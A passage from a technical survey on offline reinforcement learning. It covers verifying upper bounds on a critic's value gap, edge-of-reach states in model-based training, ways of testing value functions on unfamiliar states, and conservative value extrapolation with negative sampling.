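$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

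In the example, the first unit is never off, so it equals x + 1 exactly. The second has a negative weight, so an upper limit on V uses its lower line, αx. This gives

$$V(x)\le 10(x+1)-20\alpha x=10+(10-20\alpha)\,x.$$

With α at 0 or 1, the limit over the whole range is 20, no better than the interval bound. With α at ½, it is 10, which is the exact maximum. A program can search for the best α by gradient descent. The search doesn't have to succeed for the limit to be valid, because any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit and a bad choice only makes it looser.

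Splitting the region tightens both kinds of bound. If we cut the range at x = 0, the second unit is off on the left and the first is at most 1, so the interval bound there is 10. On the right, the first unit is at most 2 and the second at least 0, so the bound is still 20. Cutting the right-hand piece at 0.5 gives bounds of 15 and 10, and cutting the piece from 0 to 0.5 at 0.25 gives 12.5 and 10. The bound for the whole range is the highest bound of any piece, so the three cuts lower it from 20 to 12.5. If the data mean is 9, the true gap is 1, and the certified bound on the gap falls from 11 to 3.5. Linear bounds are exact after the cut at 0, because on each side every unit is either always on or always off, so V is a straight line.

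Branch and bound automates this. The program discards every piece whose upper limit is below the best value found and splits the others again. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes input splits, which cut the region as above, from neuron splits, which handle a chosen ReLU's on and off cases separately. Cutting every coordinate once produces 2,048 pieces on Hopper, 131,072 on Walker2d and 2.6 × 10³³ on Ant. Some coordinates matter much more than others, so Li, Zhong and colleagues describe a rule that cuts the one with the largest product of slope and width. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) reports that neuron splits scale better when inputs have many dimensions.

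An exact solver extends neuron splitting to every ReLU. Fixing each ReLU as on or off makes V linear, so its maximum is easy to find. Ryu and colleagues give each ReLU a variable that is 0 or 1 and pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles these on-off choices. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs but only polynomially with the number of inputs. Their main network had 48 ReLUs, while a critic with two hidden layers of 256 units has 512. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) solves the linear problem for one on-off pattern at a time. A researcher could use this to finish a climb, since it finds the exact maximum of the linear region where the climb stopped.

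*Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) considers shrinking the problem by removing connections, then readjusting the network to recover similar accuracy. For the value gap, the state that the smaller network rates highest would be a good place to start a climb on the original network, but an upper limit on the smaller network's values doesn't apply to the original.

Ryu and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the highest Q at a state. These let them skip 3% to 27% of their searches, with little loss on some tasks and more on others. When they used the upper limit in place of the maximum, the return fell from 849 to 407 on HalfCheetah and from 415 to 270 on Hopper. This suggests that the limits were well above the true maxima, even though they covered only a few action coordinates at one state.

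### How large a critic can a verifier handle?

Verifiers now handle very large networks, but mostly over very small regions. The table lists problems from the 2025 and 2026 competitions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the later one. For comparison, the last row shows a critic and a policy, each with two hidden layers of 256 units. Computing V requires both networks, because V averages Q over the policy's actions.

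| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Region to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | Pixel changes to a chosen image |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to a chosen image |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collisions) | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | The whole unit cube |
| Cersyve (safe control) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space |
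| Value gap on Hopper | about 140,000 | 11 | The whole sampling box |

Cersyve is the closest matching benchmark. According to the Cersyve proposal, most other benchmarks check only small regions around data samples or parts of the state space. Hopper still has nearly twice as many inputs as the largest Cersyve task and at least 35 times as many parameters. The SAT ReLU problems have more inputs, but their networks have only one hidden layer and were built from logical formulas.

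These sizes are not hard limits, since the competition caps the total running time for each set of problems at six hours. The 12 Cersyve problems of 2026 had a time limit of about 90 seconds each, while a researcher checking one critic could allow days. A tight bound may therefore be possible for Hopper, at least over a narrow box, but one over the full box for Ant seems unlikely with present methods.

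A certificate can also be wrong because of bugs in the verifier's code. SoundnessBench exposed bugs in several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which won both competitions. A proof in exact arithmetic also may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of a real computer. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample to lie strictly inside the permitted region, and treat output errors of up to 0.0001 separately. Errors that small are harmless when the gap is several units.

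### The limit that layer normalisation gives

Layer normalisation limits the length of the hidden vector that reaches the last layer. This gives an upper limit on the learned value with almost no extra computation, and without restricting the inputs to a box. The limit is √n times the length of the last layer's weight vector **w**, plus any constant term, where n is the number of hidden units.

The limit may be far above any value the network produces. If n is 256, **w** has a length of 20 and the constant is zero, the limit is 16 × 20 = 320. With a data mean of 90, the true gap is at most 230. This rules out a peak of 500 but cannot certify that the gap is at most 10.

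Certifying a gap of 10 would require a limit of 100, so the average recorded state would have to reach 90% of the highest value the last layer could give. V reaches that value only when the hidden vector has its full length and points along **w**. Nearly all the recorded states would therefore need almost the same hidden vector, so V could differ only slightly between good states and bad ones. The limit is tight mainly for value functions that are close to flat.

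*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) repeats Ball and colleagues' expectation that unfamiliar actions will not get much higher values than actions in the data. That may often be true, but it doesn't follow from the limit, which would allow a value of 320 in this example.

A verifier could look for a tighter bound on the same network, but layer normalisation makes this harder because it divides by a standard deviation that changes with the state. When the α,β-CROWN team built a benchmark from image transformers, they replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. A design that uses layer normalisation to guarantee a finite gap can therefore make it harder to certify that the gap is small.

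### Searching only among plausible states

The highest value in a box may belong to a state that no robot could reach, such as one with the foot above the head. To exclude such states, a researcher can fit a density model p(s), which estimates how likely a state is, and maximise V only where log p(s) is above a threshold. For images, a researcher can instead use a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image g(z), and search for the z that maximises V(g(z)).

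Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. When they changed pixels directly, the search produced images that looked nothing like the games, even with the usual smoothing tricks. They then trained a generative model on 10,000 frames of an agent's play and searched over the model's 100 input variables. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they looked for frames in which the agent valued one particular action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of the frames showed a nearly empty oxygen tank, although surfacing was then the only sensible move. In play, suffocation was the agent's main cause of death.

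The search found a real flaw, but it can only find flaws that the generative model can depict. An agent that scored 14 on real Pong frames scored −8 when it saw an ordinary model's copies of them, because the copies tended to leave out the ball. Rupprecht and colleagues restored the score to 14 by giving more weight to the details that influence the agent. In Q\*bert, though, their improved copies raised the score only from 26 to 31, compared with 64 on real frames. Their training also rewards copies that the agent evaluates the same way as the originals. This may be a drawback for a value-gap search, since it could steer the model away from images with strange values.

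A density model may rate a reachable state as impossible, in which case the search skips it. It may also rate a nonsensical state as likely, and the search may well find that state, because it seeks out states where V is high and the density model's rating is too high. The threshold is also hard to choose. In the robot's room, the square full of loose cable is plausible, but no recording touches it, so a strict threshold on a model fitted to the recordings would exclude the square that the test should find. Reporting the result at several thresholds would show how much it depends on this choice. For a simulated robot, joint limits and a check for overlapping body parts exclude many impossible states without a learned model.

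A generative model can also make certification easier by reducing the number of inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that joins an image generator to an aircraft's taxiing controller. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. A verifier could bound V(g(z)) in the same way, but the certificate would cover only images the generator can produce.

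### A proposed bracketing procedure

None of these works applies certified bounds to the value gap. The closest, *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024), trains and verifies value functions on nine control tasks. Those functions identify the states from which a system can stay safe, and the method builds networks to pass verification instead of checking an existing critic. The following procedure is therefore a proposal.

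1. Fix the region, any plausibility rule and the largest acceptable gap before looking at the results. If the policy is random, fix how V averages over its actions as well, and use the same V throughout.
2. Calculate m, the mean of V over the whole dataset, and the highest recorded value.
3. Run gradient ascent and the cross-entropy method from recorded and random states. Record the best value, L, the state that has it and the search budget.
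4. Run a verifier on the same region and record the upper limit, U, and the time allowed.
5. Report L − m and U − m together. Subtract the highest recorded value from L and U as well, to separate high values off the data from ordinary spread within it.

The earlier dataset has values from 10 to 50 and a mean of 30. With a largest acceptable gap of 25, the value function passes if the highest value the search finds is 52 and the verifier's upper limit is 54, because the gap is then between 22 and 24. It fails if the search finds a state with a value of 500, whatever the upper limit is. The result is inconclusive if the highest value found is 52 but the upper limit is 900, because the gap could be anything from 22 to 870.

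Inconclusive results will probably be common on full-sized boxes. The researcher can then repeat the calculation on smaller boxes, such as two or three standard deviations either side of the mean, and report the widest one in which the value function passes. Verifiers are also better suited to small regions around individual recorded states. A certificate for one of these regions would cover a robot that leans slightly further than in any recording, but not one that has fallen over.

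## What other tests show how values behave on unfamiliar states?

Most points in a sampling box are states that no robot will occupy. A more informative test compares the values of familiar states with those of unfamiliar states that the agent can reach or that its training relies on. Even a few of these unfamiliar states can ruin training.

### Untrained values at the end of practice runs

In ordinary offline training, every next state comes from the dataset, so the targets never use the value of an OOD state. This is not guaranteed in model-based methods, which train a dynamics model on the dataset and let the agent practise inside it, trying actions that nobody recorded. Each practice run, or rollout, starts from a recorded state and stops after a few steps, because the model's errors build up over longer runs. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims,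 Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that stopping early leaves some states whose values are used in the targets but never corrected.

Suppose the robot practises in one-step rollouts. At B it tries the sidestep. The model correctly moves it to X, the square full of cable, and the rollout ends. The target for Q(B, sidestep) is 0.9 × V(X). If V(X) is 40, the target is 36, and the sidestep looks four times as good as going straight. No rollout continues from X, so nothing lowers the 40. With two-step rollouts, some would continue from X, where the robot is stuck and earns nothing. The target for X would be 0.9 × 40 = 36, then 32.4, and so on towards 0. But squares that take two steps to reach would have the same problem, because no rollout would continue from them.

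Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. In a deterministic environment with rollouts of k steps, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it sooner. Their printed definition excludes only states that can be reached at steps 1 to k − 1. It should also exclude the recorded starting states, at step 0, because training updates them. With a discount factor of γ, an error of ε at the end of a rollout can add γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t. For example, with five-step rollouts and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 100 at the end can add about 96 at step 1.

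Earlier methods subtracted a penalty where the dynamics model was uncertain, on the theory that model errors caused poor results. To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. The penalties fell to zero, and most scores dropped sharply. The score of MOBILE, one of the strongest of these methods, fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on hopper-medium and from 87.7 to 7.2 on walker2d-medium, but only from 74.6 to 72.2 on halfcheetah-medium.

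The size of the predicted values also counts against the earlier explanation. Without a penalty, Q-values on one Walker2d dataset rose past 10¹⁰. At a discount factor of 0.99, values that large would require model rewards of about 10⁸ per step. But the agent's rewards in the learned model averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in the simulator.

Sims and colleagues then built a simple environment to isolate the cause. The state is a point on a plane, each action moves the point, and every rollout starts inside a small square and lasts 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved at first, but after about 25 rounds of training it began heading for places it had never tried, and after about 160 it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The final policy ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary one of these states. The agent learned the task when the researchers supplied the correct values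 at edge-of-reach states only, which changed the values of just 0.4% of the states during training.

That repair requires knowing the correct values, so it can diagnose the problem but can't serve as a training method. It also comes from a two-dimensional environment. The evidence for the simulated robots is less direct. RAVL, Sims and colleagues' method, trains several Q-functions and uses their lowest prediction in each target, which lowers the target where the functions disagree. With the true simulator, it scored 101.6 on hopper-medium and 101.2 on walker2d-medium, so a method that targets values worked even when the model had no errors.

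Taking the maximum value over states sampled from a box could easily miss such edge-of-reach states. A robot moves only slightly in one simulator step, so these states are probably close to the data in every coordinate, and random draws from the box almost never land there. Searching the box for the highest value may miss them too, because the search may end in a remote corner that no rollout approaches.

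An edge-of-reach state can also do harm without having the highest value. On the path of 20 squares, the correct value of the first square is about 1.35. Suppose an untrained square beside it has a false value of 5. Stepping there appears to be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot leaves the path. The highest value in the room is still the correct 10 next to the dock, and the gap is still about 5.61. The gap doesn't measure whether a false value exceeds the values of the alternatives at a single square, which is enough to mislead the robot.

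A researcher could look for the problem in the training records by measuring the distance from every next state that appears in a target to the nearest state that training updates. If a next state has no close neighbour, training uses its value but never corrects it. The researcher has to decide what counts as close, but this check needs no sampling box or simulator.

### Choosing the unfamiliar states

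If a value function was trained only on recorded states, the easiest way to get unfamiliar states is to add random noise to the recorded ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses noisy states to train a policy that returns to familiar, high-value states after straying. Its method, SCAS, counts any state missing from the dataset as out-of-distribution (OOD), so a noisy copy qualifies however small the noise is.

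The noise in SCAS is very small: for most datasets, its standard deviation is 0.003 times that of each coordinate. On Walker2d, this moves a state by a total distance of about 0.012 standard deviations. Unless V is extremely steep, it gives the noisy copy almost the same value as the original, so a test with this noise would measure little besides the slope of V near the data.

More noise creates a different problem. Random noise changes each coordinate independently, so it may combine a hip angle from mid-stride with a knee angle that never occurs with it. It will hardly ever produce a robot lying on its side, since height, tilt and joint angles would all have to change together. When Mao and colleagues raised the noise to a standard deviation of 1, returns dropped sharply on all four maze tasks they tried. They were training a policy, not testing V, but it is just as hard in a test to choose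 noise that changes states enough to matter without making them unrealistic.

A dynamics model can supply more realistic states. Because it learned from real movements, the joints in a state it predicts should fit together reasonably well. Chen and colleagues start from a recorded state, let the current policy choose an action, and use a learned model to predict the next state. Their method then lowers the values of these predicted states relative to the recorded ones. They describe this as surrounding the dataset with a soft "river" of low values.

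Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the predicted states with noisy copies. On hopper-medium, the original method scored 99.4, while the noisy versions scored 36.9, 46.1 and 18.4 as the noise variance rose from 0.05 to 0.15. But on hopper-medium-expert, the middle noise level scored 99.0 and the original 95.2. Each noisy version used only three random seeds, and the results varied widely. These scores are returns from training with different penalties, so they don't establish which states make a better test, but they show that the choice of states has large effects.

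One-step predictions miss anything that takes longer to develop, such as a fall that unfolds over 20 steps. Many of the predicted states may not be unfamiliar, because Chen and colleagues keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If half the supposed OOD states are in-distribution, even a value function that separates the two kinds perfectly will have an AUROC of only about 0.75. The model is also least reliable on unfamiliar states, which are the ones the test is about. Chen and colleagues' training already lowers the values of such states, so testing their method on them would be partly circular, like PessORL's gap measurement.

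Running the policy in a simulator avoids model errors and shows which states the policy visits. Mao and colleagues trained SCAS, CQL and TD3+BC, a method that combines Q-learning with imitation, on halfcheetah-medium-expert. They collected 50,000 states from each policy and 50,000 from the dataset, and plotted them on one two-dimensional map. CQL and TD3+BC visited regions with no data, while SCAS stayed almost entirely among familiar states.

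The map's colours show each state's best achievable value, as estimated by an agent trained in the simulator until it stopped improving. The states outside the data had extremely low values. The agent may have had little recent experience of such bad states, so its estimates there could be rough. The map also distorts distances because it reduces 17 coordinates to two. A test of V would compare CQL's own predictions with these values, because CQL may have rated the bad states correctly and reached them anyway.

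The policy's own rollouts miss states that it normally avoids. Researchers can reach more states by disturbing the robot. Mao and colleagues added noise to the actions for a varying number of steps per run, which pushed the robots into new but physically possible states. This method needs a simulator or a real robot, so it loses the main convenience of the value gap, which needs neither. The collected states also go out of date when the policy changes.

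In a known environment, a researcher can create unfamiliar states by deleting data. Mao and colleagues deleted every record that touched one corner of a 3 by 5 rectangular maze, a region of 1.5 by 2.5 that covers a quarter of the floor, and then started the agent at random places inside it. SCAS left the region after 22.8 steps on average, and IQL, which learns only from recorded actions, took 37.7. Deleting data separates familiar from unfamiliar states exactly, and the deleted records can help establish the correct values. But the researcher chose the region, and a missing corner bordered by data on two sides may be much easier than a new kind of obstacle. The roundabout experiment with mixed traffic held out combinations instead of places, and a test of missing corners would not have predicted its results.

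### Comparing the two sets of values

A researcher can compute the AUROC of V by comparing its value for every familiar state with its value for every unfamiliar one. States from the same run resemble one another, so a thousand states from one run contain much less information than a thousand from separate runs. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole runs.

AUROC mixes the effect of unfamiliarity with ordinary differences between good and bad states. Suppose five recorded states have values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a small disturbance lowers each value by 1. AUROC is 0.6, not far above chance, because a disturbed copy of a good state still has a higher value than most of the recorded states. If the disturbance raises each value by 1 instead, AUROC is 0.4.

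Paired differences remove this effect by comparing each recorded state s with its own disturbed copy s̃:

$$d(s)=V(\tilde{s})-V(s).$$

In the first case every difference is −1, and in the second every difference is +1. The researcher can report the median difference and the share of pairs in which the value fell, which would be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

A positive difference can be correct, because noise that moves the robot a little closer to the dock should raise its value. The same can happen when the test states come from a dynamics model, since a successful robot's next state is usually closer to the reward. For example, V(A) is 8.1 and V(B) is 9, so even a perfect value function would give a positive difference if A were paired with B. It is fairer to compare the recorded next state with the next state that the model predicts for the policy's action from the same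 starting state.

Upper quantiles are better for detecting a small group of very high values, which neither AUROC nor the median difference would reveal. For example, 99% of states have values at or below the 99th percentile. A researcher can subtract the familiar states' 99th percentile from the unfamiliar states'. Unlike a maximum, this difference doesn't keep growing as the sample grows. In the earlier example of normally distributed values, the 99th percentile is about 13.5 below the data mean at any sample size, and more draws only make the estimate more precise.

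The 99th percentile can miss a problem that affects fewer than one state in a hundred. In the experiment on the plane, the agent learned only when 0.4% of the states were corrected. A 99th percentile computed over all the states could have stayed the same while the values of those few exploded. The 99.9th percentile would catch a group of that size, but the test must include at least 10,000 states for about ten to lie above it. Finding rarer peaks takes a search such as gradient ascent.

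### Reporting by distance from the data

A single figure for all unfamiliar states depends heavily on how many in the sample are near the familiar states and how many are far from them. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) offer a way to separate near states from far ones in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*. Their environments are artificial control tasks whose states stay inside a cube during training. The cube has sides of length 1 and one dimension for each coordinate of the state. A fixed neural network defines the best action at every state, inside or outside the cube, so the researchers can measure exactly how far an agent's action is from the best one.

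They place states outside the cube into bands according to

$$E(s)=2\max_i|s_i-0.5|-1.$$

In two dimensions, the state (0.5, 1.05) has a largest coordinate distance from the centre of 0.55, so its E is 0.1, which puts it in the nearest band, from 0 to 0.2. The state (1.15, 0.5) has an E of 0.3 and is in the second band. The fifth and last band ends at E = 1, where the enlarged cube is twice as wide as the original.

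Pleiss and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, on tasks that varied in size and difficulty. On average, the agents performed 1.38% worse in the nearest band than inside the cube, and 5.10% worse in the farthest. The 5.10% loss is larger than it sounds, because always choosing the middle of the action range already scores 0.75 out of 1 on their measure. The loss is therefore about a fifth of the range between that trivial policy and a perfect one. Agents that did better inside the cube also tended to lose more in the farthest band.

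Pooling the bands could hide a pattern like this. In the default task, states have eight coordinates. If a researcher drew states uniformly from the whole region outside the original cube, about 57% would fall in the farthest band and 1.3% in the nearest. Suppose a value function has an AUROC of 0.4 in the nearest band and 0.99 in the others. Its pooled AUROC would be about 0.98, even though it does worse than chance on states just outside the data, which are probably the ones an agent is most likely to reach.

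These results are about the agent's actions, not V. The environments would also be good for testing V, but a separation test would make little sense there because the correct optimal value is the same inside and outside the cube. The agent can earn at most 1 per step, and an optimal policy earns it from every state, so at the start of a 100-step run with a discount factor of 0.99, that value is about 63.4. Any trend in V with distance would be an error, apart from the small loss caused by the agent's imperfect actions.

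Hopper has no such cube, so a researcher needs another measure of distance, such as the distance to the nearest recorded state with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. This treats every coordinate as equally important and ignores correlations between them, so an impossible bend of the knee may count as near while a harmless increase in speed counts as far. Plotting the median and an upper quantile of V in each distance band, along with the number of states, would at least show where the values change and how much evidence there is.

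### Comparing predicted and achieved returns

A value function can rank states well and still get their values wrong. Calibration tests compare a prediction with the discounted return that the policy goes on to collect:

$$e(s)=V(s)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The robot collects 9 at B, as predicted, so the error is 0. It collects nothing at X, so a prediction of 40 has an error of 40.

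In the CQL paper, Kumar and colleagues subtracted the policy's actual return from its predicted value. On hopper-medium, the difference was −7.48 for CQL and 4.32 for BEAR. For ensembles that use the lowest of several Q-functions, it was in the hundreds of thousands or higher. RAVL also uses the lowest of several Q-functions, and its values did not explode on Walker2d, but it also trains on the policy's own rollouts and includes a term that keeps the Q-functions different.

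CQL is designed to underestimate, so a negative error is intended. BEAR's estimate was closer to the truth, even though its action-value gap on the same dataset was positive and CQL's was generally negative. Someone looking only at the gaps would not have guessed that BEAR was more accurate here.

Mao and colleagues also ran SCAS policies for 1,000 episodes and compared the average return with the learned Q-values during training. The two stayed close, but without the SCAS term, the Q-values diverged early in training.

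These averages cover states the policy normally visits, so they reveal little about V's values on unfamiliar states. Errors can also cancel. If V is 20 too high at half the states and 20 too low at the rest, the average error is zero. A value function that gives every state the average return also has an average error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, adding 30 to accurate values makes every prediction 30 too high but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

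A simulator that can start from any state allows a stronger test. The researcher runs the policy many times from each chosen OOD state and reports the size of the value function's error in each distance band. This is the only test discussed here that can show whether a high value at an unfamiliar state is wrong. It also needs the most resources, and outside a simulator it may mean deliberately putting a robot or a patient in danger.

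### Recognising unfamiliar states by other signals

An agent can use a detector separate from V to recognise that it has reached an unfamiliar state. The detector could stop the robot or call for help even if V gave every state the same value. The detector's accuracy is therefore no evidence of whether V is low or inflated at unfamiliar states.

Disagreement within an ensemble is a common signal that a state is unfamiliar, but it depends on what the ensemble predicts. Sims and colleagues found that Q-functions disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than at other states in their simple environment, but dynamics models can agree at those same states. In the room, five models may all predict correctly that the robot will stick at X, while five Q-functions give X five different values because none of them has trained there. PessORL's penalty would largely miss a state like X, because its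 weights come from disagreement between dynamics models.

The two signals overlap in practice. Sims and colleagues found that the variance of their Q-functions correlated with the model-uncertainty penalty of MOPO, an earlier method, at 0.49 on a Hopper dataset, 0.43 on a Walker2d dataset and 0.27 on a HalfCheetah dataset. They suggest that this overlap explains why penalties designed for model errors had been suppressing inflated values by accident.

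A detector can also check whether the value function agrees with the dynamics model. It compares V(s) with an estimate made by simulating one or more steps and adding the rewards to the discounted value of the final state. If V(X) is 40 and the model predicts that the robot will stay on X and earn nothing, the one-step estimate is 36 and the two-step estimate is 32.4. At B, where the values are correct, the value function and the simulation both give 9 for going straight. The check misses an overrated state if the simulated steps lead to another overrated state whose value makes the estimate match V(s).

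Another option is to train a classifier to tell recorded states from generated ones, such as noisy copies or model predictions. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes those two groups, so it may detect noise perfectly and still classify an unfamiliar state, such as a fallen robot, as recorded. Its test should therefore use a kind of unfamiliar state that it did not train on.

AUROC can score any of these signals in place of V. The result depends heavily on the test set. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, a network's confidence separated photographs perfectly from random noise but not from noise that a search had altered.

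A detector with a high AUROC may still raise mostly false alarms in use, because unfamiliar states are often rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar states and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If one state in a hundred is unfamiliar, 10,000 states will produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An engineer would need to know the false-alarm rate at the threshold the robot will use, as well as the AUROC.

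The table lists the tests by what a researcher can learn from each.

| Test | Question it answers | Access it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of training targets | Which values does training use but never correct? | Training records and a distance measure | Unfamiliar states that training never uses |
| AUROC of V | How often do familiar states outrank unfamiliar ones? | V, the dataset and chosen OOD states | Rare peaks |
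| Paired differences | Does V fall when a familiar state changes in a given way? | V, the dataset and noise or a dynamics model | Changes that also alter the correct value |
| Upper quantiles | How high are the highest-rated few percent of OOD states? | V, the dataset and thousands of OOD states | Peaks rarer than the chosen quantile |
| V by distance band | How does V change further from the data? | V, OOD states and a distance measure | Dangerous states that the measure counts as near |
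| Calibration | Does the predicted return match the achieved one? | A simulator or real trials | States where no run starts, and errors that cancel in an average |
| Separate OOD detector | Can another signal recognise unfamiliar states? | An ensemble, a dynamics model or generated states | Inflated values in V itself |

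## Should unfamiliar states have lower values at all?

Measuring whether a value function rates unfamiliar states below familiar ones doesn't show whether it should. Some unfamiliar states are better than anything in the data, and a low value for such a state is an error. People who lower these values on purpose accept some errors in order to influence where the agent goes.

### Values that fall with distance from the data

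In *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) argue that unfamiliar states should have lower values when the data come from an expert. They reason that a state just beside the expert's route is probably worse than the route, because otherwise the expert would have gone there. This assumption is compatible with the recordings. The expert's results don't depend on what it would do in states it never reaches, so the recordings fit any behaviour there and don't determine those states' values.

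They call a value function conservatively extrapolated if it matches the expert's values on the expert's states and falls steadily with distance from them. Let 𝒰 be the set of states the expert can visit, V_e the expert's true value function, and Π(s) the state in 𝒰 nearest to s. The two conditions are

$$V(s)\approx V_e(s)\ \text{ if } s\in\mathcal{U},\qquad V(s)\approx V_e(\Pi(s))-\lambda\,\lVert s-\Pi(s)\rVert\ \text{ if } s\notin\mathcal{U},$$

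each to within a small error, δ_V. The constant λ sets how quickly values fall.

Suppose each square on the 20-square path to the dock has a clear, unvisited square beside it. With λ at 1.1, each side square has a value 1.1 below its neighbour on the path. If the robot slips sideways from the second-to-last square, it can move back to the square it left, worth 9, or forward to a side square worth 10 − 1.1 = 8.9. A planner that compares these values moves back. With λ at 0.5, the side square ahead would be worth 9.5, and the robot would continue beside the path.

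On clear floor, both routes take the same number of moves, so correct values would tie at 9. The conservative values break the tie in favour of the route the recordings cover, which is sensible if the robot can't tell clear floor from loose cable.

The conditions can hold even when values separate unfamiliar states from familiar ones poorly. A side square near the dock has a higher value than a path square far from the dock, and the AUROC over these 40 squares is only about 0.64. Paired differences fit the conditions much better, because every side square's value is exactly 1.1 below its neighbour's. The true gap is about 5.61 with or without the side squares, since none of them has the highest value.

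### When the agent corrects itself

Luo and colleagues prove that giving unfamiliar states lower values can keep an agent near the demonstrations. Their policy considers actions similar to the one behaviour cloning suggests, uses a learned dynamics model to predict where each would lead, and takes the action whose predicted next state has the highest value. If the agent starts at one of the expert's states, it stays within a distance r of those states for the whole run. If the expert's value also rises by at least a fixed amount at every step, the agent gets close to the goal.

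The proof applies to environments without randomness. It assumes that the cloned policy is nearly right on the expert's states, that the dynamics model is accurate close to those states, and that small mistakes are correctable. The last assumption means that from any state within r of the demonstrations, some action similar to the expert's reduces the distance from them to at most κ times what it was, where κ is less than 1. A robot that has fallen off a cliff or whose wheels are jammed on square X has no such action.

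Finally, λ must be large enough:

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{2L_VL_\Pi L_M\,\zeta+2\delta_V+2L_V\delta_M}{(1-\kappa)\,r}.$$

Here ζ is how far the policy may depart from the cloned action, and δ_M is the error of the dynamics model. The three constants L limit how sharply the values, the nearest expert state and the next state can change. The numerator is roughly the most value the agent could gain in one step by continuing, plus allowances for error. The denominator is how much closer a correction brings the agent to the data. In the grid example, continuing gains at most 1 and turning back brings the robot one square closer to the data, so λ must exceed 1.

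To train such a function, Luo and colleagues use negative sampling. Their algorithm, VINS (Value Iteration with Negative Sampling), adds Gaussian noise to a recorded state s to make a nearby state s̃, and adds this term to the usual training objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\bar V(s)-\lambda\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert-V(\tilde s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where V̄ is a slowly updated copy of V. If s is square B, with a value of 9, and the noise moves the robot half a square, the target for s̃ is 9 − 0.55 = 8.45. Training lowers V(s̃) if it is 12 and raises it if it is 3. PessORL's penalty, by contrast, only ever pushes an unfamiliar state down.

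The target treats s as the nearest expert state to s̃. This is reasonable when the expert's states form a thin curve in a high-dimensional space, because random noise then moves a state mostly away from the curve rather than along it. Luo and colleagues warn that the same noise may make little sense for camera images.

They tested VINS on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object or push one to a target. The agent learned from 100 or 200 successful runs of a trained policy, without interacting with the environment itself. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over ten random seeds.

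| Task and number of runs | Behaviour cloning | VINS | VINS without negative sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, 100 | 66.8 | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Pick and place, 200 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Push, 100 | 37.3 | 44.0 | 29.3 |
| Push, 200 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 38.7 |

The last column is the best evidence here for giving unfamiliar states lower values. Removing negative sampling changes only the values that the policy search uses, and success falls below that of plain cloning in every row. Searching for high-valued next states apparently reduces success unless something shapes the values near the data. With negative sampling, the advantage over cloning shrinks as demonstrations are added, from 8.9 points to 2.0 on pick and place. Success rates are also only indirect evidence of self-correction, since they don't record whether the arm moved back towards the expert's states.

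Good values weren't enough by themselves, either. When the policy searched all actions instead of only those near the cloned action, success dropped to between 14.3% and 43.6%. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics raised success to between 40.7% and 62.3%, so errors in the model explain part of the drop.

### When an unfamiliar state is a good one

Suppose every recorded crossing approaches the dock from the left. Square D, on the dock's right, is also one move from the dock, so its true value is 10. The expert never visited D only because it never started on that side. The conservative rule, with λ = 1.1 and C two squares away, gives D a value of 7.8, which is 2.2 too low. A value function that ranked D below every state on the 20-square path would have to value it below 1.35, an error of more than 8.6.

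The argument from the expert's choices is even weaker for a dataset such as hopper-medium, where Li and colleagues measured the value gap. A half-trained policy collected that data. It may never reach a state simply because it hasn't learned how to, and some of the states it misses could be the best ones.

Two recent papers study the drawbacks of excessive caution, but their evidence concerns unfamiliar actions at recorded states rather than unfamiliar states. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that many methods underrate untried actions close to the data. The convex hull of a dataset contains every weighted average of its points, which here are state-action pairs. Yao and colleagues add a surrounding neighbourhood of limited width and argue that a Q-function can safely generalise within the combined region.

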